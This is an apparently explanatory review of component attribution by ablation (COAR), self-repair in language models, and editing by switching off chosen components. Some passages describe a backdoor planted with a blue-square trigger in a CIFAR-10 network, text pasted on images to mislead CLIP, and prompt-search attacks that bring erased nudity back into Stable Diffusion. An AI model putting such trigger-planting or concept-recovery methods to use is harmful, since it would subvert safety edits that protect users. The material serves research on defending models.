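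COAR needs many runs of the network, but fewer than the table lists. On CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the trials lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65. On ImageNet, Shah and colleagues found that COAR still beat leave-one-out with a fifth of the trials, or 20,000 runs. This is slightly fewer than leave-one-out needs to test all 22,720 filters, so COAR's advantage there does not come from using more computation. But when there are fewer trials than scores to estimate, plain least squares has no unique solution, so anyone repeating the experiment needs a penalty or some other rule for choosing one.

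A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for about 42% of the variation in the margin across random subsets ($0.65^2 \approx 0.42$), compared with 12% for leave-one-out. This improvement is useful for ranking possible ablations. But each test switches off 1,136 filters at once, so the result is about the combined scores of large random groups. It is weak evidence about any single filter, or about small groups chosen for their scores, as in the editing method.

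More trials would remove only part of the error. In ordinary least squares with $N$ components and $m$ trials, estimation error adds roughly $N/(m-N)$ times the variance that the best weighted sum would leave unexplained. This factor is about 0.29 for the ResNet-50. Unlimited trials would therefore raise the correlation from 0.65 to about 0.73, still leaving nearly half of the variation unexplained. The calculation is rough, but for CIFAR-10 it predicts that using a fifth of the trials lowers the correlation by 0.06, close to the 0.05 that Shah and colleagues report. Most of the variation that COAR misses on the ResNet-50 probably comes from interactions between filters, which no weighted sum can represent.

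### When components interact

Shah and colleagues suggest decision trees as one alternative to a weighted sum. A tree could describe the two filters exactly by checking whether A is on and, if not, whether B is. But 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs, so any method that models interactions needs a way to find the few that matter.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that when several units of a language model's input have a strong joint effect on its response, smaller groups of the same units usually have strong effects too. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, relies on this pattern. It fits many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and then extracts the most important interactions from the trees.

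They compared this with LASSO, a linear regression with the same kind of penalty that datamodels use. The task was to choose which attention heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They worked on three layers (96 heads) at a time, from the beginning, middle or end of the network. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Then they used each fitted function to select the best heads and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions.

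ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than LASSO in all three groups of layers and at every level of pruning tested. It also gave higher accuracy than the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the fitted function in the later layers. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart, and the improvements of about 20% in its abstract are for input features such as words, not heads. With 111 test questions, a difference of a few percentage points in any one comparison could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern because the differences are all in the same direction.

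This is good evidence that a weighted sum loses useful information when one removes many heads. It is less clear how much it loses under COAR's usual settings. Butler and colleagues drew subsets uniformly, so a typical trial removed about half the heads, and about a quarter of trials removed both heads in a pair that can replace each other. At an ablation fraction of 5%, one in 400 trials would remove both. Their approach also handled 96 units, while COAR handled tens of thousands.

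Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, cite COAR and object that many such methods assume additive effects. They fit a non-linear function to find interactions between pairs and triplets of input particles. But they perturb these particles rather than the network's components, so their results do not test COAR's assumption that component effects are additive.

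### What ablation measures

Setting a filter's weights to zero produces a different network from the one that training without the filter would have produced, because the later layers learned to work with the filter's usual output. A zero in its place may give them a combination of inputs they never received in training. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablation is not removal, and explain that COAR aims to predict the change in output that ablation causes.

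They also tried halving the activations of the chosen filters in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 instead of zeroing them. The new scores were similar to the old ones and also predicted the effects of zeroing, so the scores don't depend on switching filters off completely. But this is a mild test, because halving still moves an activation toward zero. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another image, could move it in a different direction.

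Studies of language models have found a further complication called self-repair, in which other components make up for part of the loss after someone ablates an important one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined this in the smallest version of GPT-2 with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in supplying the name. Yet ablating all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

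This is the two-filter example in a real network. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component under any method that uses only a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They instead measure each head's effect twice, once with the main heads on and once with them off, and look for an increase. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ablating one head at a time.

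COAR's random subsets sometimes switch off main heads and backups together, so its scores can in principle reflect backups, but this would rarely happen. If heads were the components and the ablation fraction were 2.5%, all three main heads would be off together in only about three of 200,000 trials. Someone who suspects a backup would do better to ablate the main components first and then run COAR on the rest.

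Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that other components react to an ablation at all. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. They changed the signal in these neurons gradually, rather than deleting it, from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 directions they tested downstream (mostly individual neurons and parts of attention heads), 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. On this account, the apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model, which shrinks when the main signal does.

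The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, but it raises a problem for any method that sets components to zero. Zero is a different distance from a neuron's normal value on each input, so the same ablation can disturb the model much more on some examples than on others. Differences in a component's score between examples may partly reflect this. The proportional pattern also doesn't support COAR's weighted sum, because two neurons interact if the effect of one depends on the strength of the other.

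One can reply to these objections that COAR predicts the effect of the stated intervention. That is enough for someone who plans to set certain filters to zero and needs to know what will happen, including any self-repair. It does not justify concluding from a score near zero that the intact network makes no use of the filter.

Contributions computed without intervening on the network may not predict the effects of interventions. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, which score the answers of language models. The final score is a linear function of the last layer's activations, so one can split it exactly into a contribution from each component. These contributions did not predict the effect of replacing a component's activations with those from a different answer. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, though each average covers only three pairs of answers.

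### Comparing two models by their component scores

Shah and colleagues suggest that future work could use component scores to compare models or learning algorithms. Subtracting one model's scores from another's would not work, because the components of separately trained networks do not correspond to each other as datamodel weights do. For example, Ahmad and colleagues found that the same true-or-false judgement depended mainly on a neuron in layer 18 of Llama, but on neurons in layers 22 and 24 of Qwen.

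Shah and colleagues propose using the scores as a kernel, a measure of how similar two examples are. Suppose a network has two filters, whose scores are (1, 0.5) on one photograph and (0.8, 0.6) on another. The dot product is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and it doesn't depend on the order of the filters. Researchers could calculate it for every pair of photographs in each of two networks, then look for pairs that are similar in one network but not in the other. There is some evidence that these similarities are meaningful, because in a collection of celebrity portraits, the images with the most similar scores often shared a hair colour or background, and some showed the same person. Researchers would still have to guess which feature is responsible for a difference between the networks and test it on altered images, as in ModelDiff.

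Subtracting scores makes more sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, because their components correspond, provided that both sets of scores come from the same ablation method and fraction. Even then, a component's score can change when the component itself doesn't. In the two-filter example, if fine-tuning destroyed filter B but left A unchanged, A's score at an ablation fraction of 5% would rise from 0.15 to 3.

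## Editing a model by switching off chosen components

Component scores predict how ablating certain components will change a model's prediction. To edit a model, one starts with the desired change and looks for components whose ablation would produce it. Shah and colleagues call their method for this COAR-Edit. It needs no further training and changes the network only by setting some components to zero.

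### From scores to an edit

An edit should change the predictions on a set of target examples and leave those on a set of reference examples alone. Write $T$ and $R$ for the two sets. As before, $f(z, C')$ is the output after ablating $C'$, so $f(z, \emptyset)$ is the output of the intact network. Shah and colleagues call an edit $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-effective if

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\,|f(z, C') - f(z, \emptyset)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{T}\,|f(z, C') - f(z, \emptyset)| \ge \delta.$$

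The definition uses absolute values, so gains on some reference examples can't cancel losses on others. A rise in the target margins also counts the same as a fall, so the person making the edit has to choose the direction.

Trying every set of components is out of the question. A ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters has almost two trillion sets of just three. COAR-Edit instead goes through the components one at a time:

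1. Estimate COAR scores for every target and reference example.
2. For each component $j$, compare its average score on the two sets with a t-statistic:

$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j(T) - \mu_j(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_j^2(R)/|R|}}.$$

3. Rank the components by $t_j$. To raise the margins on the targets, ablate the $k$ components with the lowest values. To lower them, ablate the $k$ with the highest.
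4. Choose $k$ by running the edited network on separate validation examples.

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the component's scores over a set, and $|T|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of target and reference examples. Suppose a filter has a mean score of −0.4 on 10 targets and 0 on 50 references, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. The denominator is $\sqrt{0.04/10 + 0.04/50} \approx 0.069$, so $t$ is about −5.8. Because the mean score is negative on the targets and zero on the references, ablating the filter should improve predictions on the targets and leave those on the references roughly unchanged.

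Dividing by the standard error favours filters whose effects are consistent across targets. If the mean of −0.4 came from one target with a score of −4 and nine with a score of 0, $t$ would be only about −1.1.

The statistic can also mislead, because it depends on the difference between the two means. A filter with a mean of 0 on the targets and 0.4 on the references would also get −5.8, but ablating it would damage the references and do nothing for the targets, so it helps to check both means before ablating anything. Because the method picks the most extreme of thousands of noisy scores, the real effect will tend to be smaller than predicted, so it is better to choose $k$ by measuring the edited network.

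### Five experiments

Shah and colleagues tried the method on five tasks, one of which used two datasets.

| Model and aim | Ablated | Result on targets | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet: correct one error | 3 filters in the example shown | "Keyboard" becomes "ballpoint pen" | Median accuracy drop of 0.2 points over all such edits |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet: forget "chain-link fence" | 8 filters | Accuracy falls from 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
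| ResNet-50, Waterbirds: improve the worst group | 210 filters | 64% to 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| ResNet-50, CelebA: improve the worst group | 26 filters | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy falls by 5 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: disable a planted trigger | 25 filters | 37% to 84% | Accuracy without the trigger changes by at most 1 point |
| CLIP: ignore text pasted on images | 300 rows of weights | 51% to 89% (synthetic), 54% to 86% (real) | Accuracy without the text preserved |

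For the first task, the target was one misclassified photograph and the references were 50 random ones. Shah and colleagues made a separate edit for every error in the ImageNet validation set and corrected them all. The median edit lowered validation accuracy from 75.36% to 75.18%, a net loss of about 90 correct predictions across the set's 50,000 images. Some individual images changed much more than the average. After the edit in the table, some margins fell by more than 5, and the most affected images tended to show pen-like objects.

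To make the network forget chain-link fences, they used 10 photographs of fences as targets. The edit lowered accuracy on the class by 46 percentage points on ordinary photographs, and by 27 points on both sketches and a set of images with altered settings and styles. They repeated the experiment with folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers, ablating 15 filters each time, and got similar results.

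The third task concerned groups that a classifier handles badly because they are rare in its training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, the worst group was waterbirds on land backgrounds, and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it was blond men. The CelebA edit raised accuracy averaged over the groups from 84% to 90% but lowered accuracy averaged over all images.

For the fourth, Shah and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a chosen answer, by adding a small blue square to half of the airplane images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The trained network then labeled many other objects as airplanes when the image contained the square, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 37%. The targets were images with the square, and the references were the same images without it. After the edit, the correlation between the outputs on the two versions of each image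 rose from 0.41 to 0.92.

The last task used CLIP to classify photographs of household objects. Pasting a word such as "taxi" onto a photograph often made CLIP answer with that word. The researchers chose which components to switch off using synthetic text alone, and the edit also worked on photographs with real text attacks. This is the paper's best evidence that an edit can affect a general behaviour, beyond the images used to choose the components.

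The main text and the appendix give different numbers of examples for these edits. For the worst-group tests, the main text gives 20 images from each group, while the appendix gives 10 targets and 10 references for Waterbirds and 20 of each for CelebA. For CLIP, the main text gives 15 pairs and the appendix gives 25. For the trigger, the main text gives ten pairs, but the appendix describes sampling ten examples and then refers to "these two examples". All of these numbers are small, so the claim that a few examples are enough still holds, but anyone repeating the work would have to find the right number themselves.

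### How strong the evidence is

The results show that ablating a few well-chosen components can change a network's behaviour in a fairly specific way. COAR's accuracy tests, which ablated large random groups of components, could not establish this.

Some of the tasks were easier than they sound. Shah and colleagues point out that the worst-group edits don't need group labels for the training set, but the researchers did need them for a validation set, where they tracked worst-group accuracy to choose how many filters to ablate. In the backdoor test, they already knew the trigger and could paste it onto any image. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually can't do this, and COAR-Edit offers no way to discover the trigger.

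The main text also doesn't compare COAR-Edit directly with other editing methods. It describes the worst-group improvements as comparable to those from specialised training methods, but doesn't run them side by side. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. They wanted to find out whether component scores are useful for editing, and whether large models can be edited without gradients. This fairly answers the objection that another editor might do better, but it makes it more important to compare edits guided by COAR with edits guided by simpler scores, such as those from ablating each component alone. The main text makes this comparison for predictions but not for edits.

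Lower accuracy doesn't show that the network has lost the information, either. After the chain-link fence edit, it still recognised 20% of the fences, while guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Even an accuracy of zero could mean only that the last layers no longer use information that the earlier ones still compute. One could test this by freezing the edited network, training a new final layer on its activations and checking whether it can recognise the class again. Without such a test, it is more accurate to say that the class was suppressed than that it was forgotten.

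### Whether finding a behaviour helps to change it

Finding the components responsible for a behaviour may not help someone change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that it did not help with editing facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact with causal tracing. They added noise to the model's representation of the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model stopped predicting the right answer. Then they restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They edited the fact mainly with ROME, which rewrites the weights in one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If locating a fact helps with editing it, edits should work best in the layers where restoring the activations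 recovers the most probability.

Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where these edits are usually made, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

This may be partly a ceiling effect, since ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. An edit in one layer could then override what another contributes, so tracing where a fact is stored may not show which layer to edit.

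In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked what a successful edit proves about where a behavior is located in a model. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter language model's answers more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They first chose the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to each. This worked much better than doing the same to random heads. But when they used training to find the best possible edit at each location, edits to 16 random heads were often as good as edits to the chosen ones, and about as good as fine-tuning the corresponding weights throughout the model. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, editing a single head was enough in five cases.

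Shah and colleagues think their experiments support the view that locating a behaviour helps with editing it. The three papers involve different kinds of edit, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

COAR-Edit makes the same kind of change whose effect COAR's scores predict. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring activations, which is a poor guide to the effect of rewriting weights. Location also matters more when the edit is simple. An edit found by training can work at almost any location, but setting a component to zero works only if it is the right component. Wang and Veitch's results fit this pattern, since location mattered for their simple edit but not for the optimal one.

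COAR's success is good evidence that its scores help with ablation, but weak evidence that they would help someone choose which weights to fine-tune. It also doesn't show that the network stores what it learned about fences in eight filters, because other sets of filters might have worked as well.

Other recent work on language models is mixed. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that edits facts through selected neurons, and the edits were less successful when random neurons were used instead. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove targeted capabilities, but distinguishes this damage from reliably removing knowledge. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), whether locating components works better than choosing them at random depends on the task. The paper argues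 that locating helps mainly with factual knowledge held in the feed-forward layers, because the circuits there change little during further training.

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns facts, because they are the easiest to define and measure, and that other kinds of learning may behave differently. This would limit how far any of these findings generalise. COAR-Edit's main experiments are all on image classifiers, so they are hard to place in a dispute that is mostly about language models.

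### Erasing concepts from image generators

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, extended component attribution to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many steps. They treated every individual weight as a component. Fitting COAR's regression would have taken far too many trials, each of them slow, so they replaced it with an approximation:

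$$\text{score of weight } w_i = w_i \,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

Here $J$ measures how strongly the model expresses a concept. If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, the score is 0.1, so setting the weight to zero should lower $J$ by about 0.1. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the weights. The same kind of approximation poorly predicted the effects of ablating a ResNet-50's filters. It should work better here because it is most accurate for small changes, and zeroing a few weights is a smaller change than zeroing whole filters. Nguyen and colleagues checked the approximation on 1,000 random ablations and report a good correlation.

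To erase a concept, they define $J$ as the squared difference between the noise the model predicts when prompted with the concept and when given an empty prompt. Ablating the weights with the highest scores makes the two predictions more alike, so the prompt loses its effect. They used this method, CAD-Erase, on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, ablating about 0.1% of the weights in the layers they edited. For each object, they generated 500 images and counted how many contained the object according to a classifier. The table shows averages over the ten objects.

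| Method | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| CAD-Erase | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| ESD | 0.7% | 51.2% |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE | 0.1% | 77.8% |

ConceptPrune is the closest comparison because it also removes parameters, and CAD-Erase beats it on both measures. ESD fine-tunes the model, while UCE and RECE rewrite weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the image. Nguyen and colleagues describe CAD-Erase as on a par with UCE and RECE, but this overstates its results. RECE erased more and did less damage, and a loss of seven points on other objects is not negligible. These results agree with Shah and colleagues' expectation that ablation is not the best way to edit a model.

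The outcome also depended on which layers they chose weights from. The table shows results for feed-forward layers. When they ablated weights in the cross-attention layers instead, the model still produced the erased object 25% of the time, and recognition of other objects fell to 42%.

CAD-Erase did better at suppressing nudity. On a standard set of 4,702 prompts, it cut the number of exposed body parts found by a detector from 798 to 43, compared with 62 for the best competitor, without reducing the quality of ordinary images. The reduction was smaller on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the count fell from 514 to 157.

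The method can also strengthen a concept by ablating weights with negative scores. With a version of $J$ based on the model's training loss and five example images, the share of recognisable cassette players rose from 7.2% to 27.6%. The same technique could strengthen harmful concepts, and in a test on nudity the detector's count rose from 798 to 991.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a recovery test, which the main COAR experiments lack. They used two attacks that have full access to the edited model and search for prompts that bring the erased concept back. Against CAD-Erase, the attacks succeeded 69% and 68% of the time for nudity, 46% and 56% for parachutes, and 18% and 22% for tench, a kind of fish. Nguyen and colleagues take the results as further support for the idea that a few weights store each concept, because several other methods were easier to attack. But an attack can only recover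 what the model can still produce, so for nudity at least, CAD-Erase suppressed the concept without removing it.

### Checking an edit

Someone who has made an edit of this kind can check it as follows:

1. Test it on new target examples, which played no part in estimating the scores or choosing how many components to ablate.
2. Measure accuracy on every other class or group separately, and look closely at examples that resemble the targets. An average over 1,000 classes can hide the loss of one.
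3. Repeat both tests on shifted data, such as sketches or photographs from another source.
4. Ablate the same number of randomly chosen components, several times over, and compare the results. The random components should come from the same layers as the chosen ones. When COAR-Edit corrected ImageNet errors, it mostly selected filters near the output, so random filters from the whole network would be too weak a control.
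5. If the aim is to remove information, try to recover it by retraining the last layer, fine-tuning briefly or searching for prompts that bring it back. A failed attempt is only weak evidence of removal, because a stronger one might succeed.
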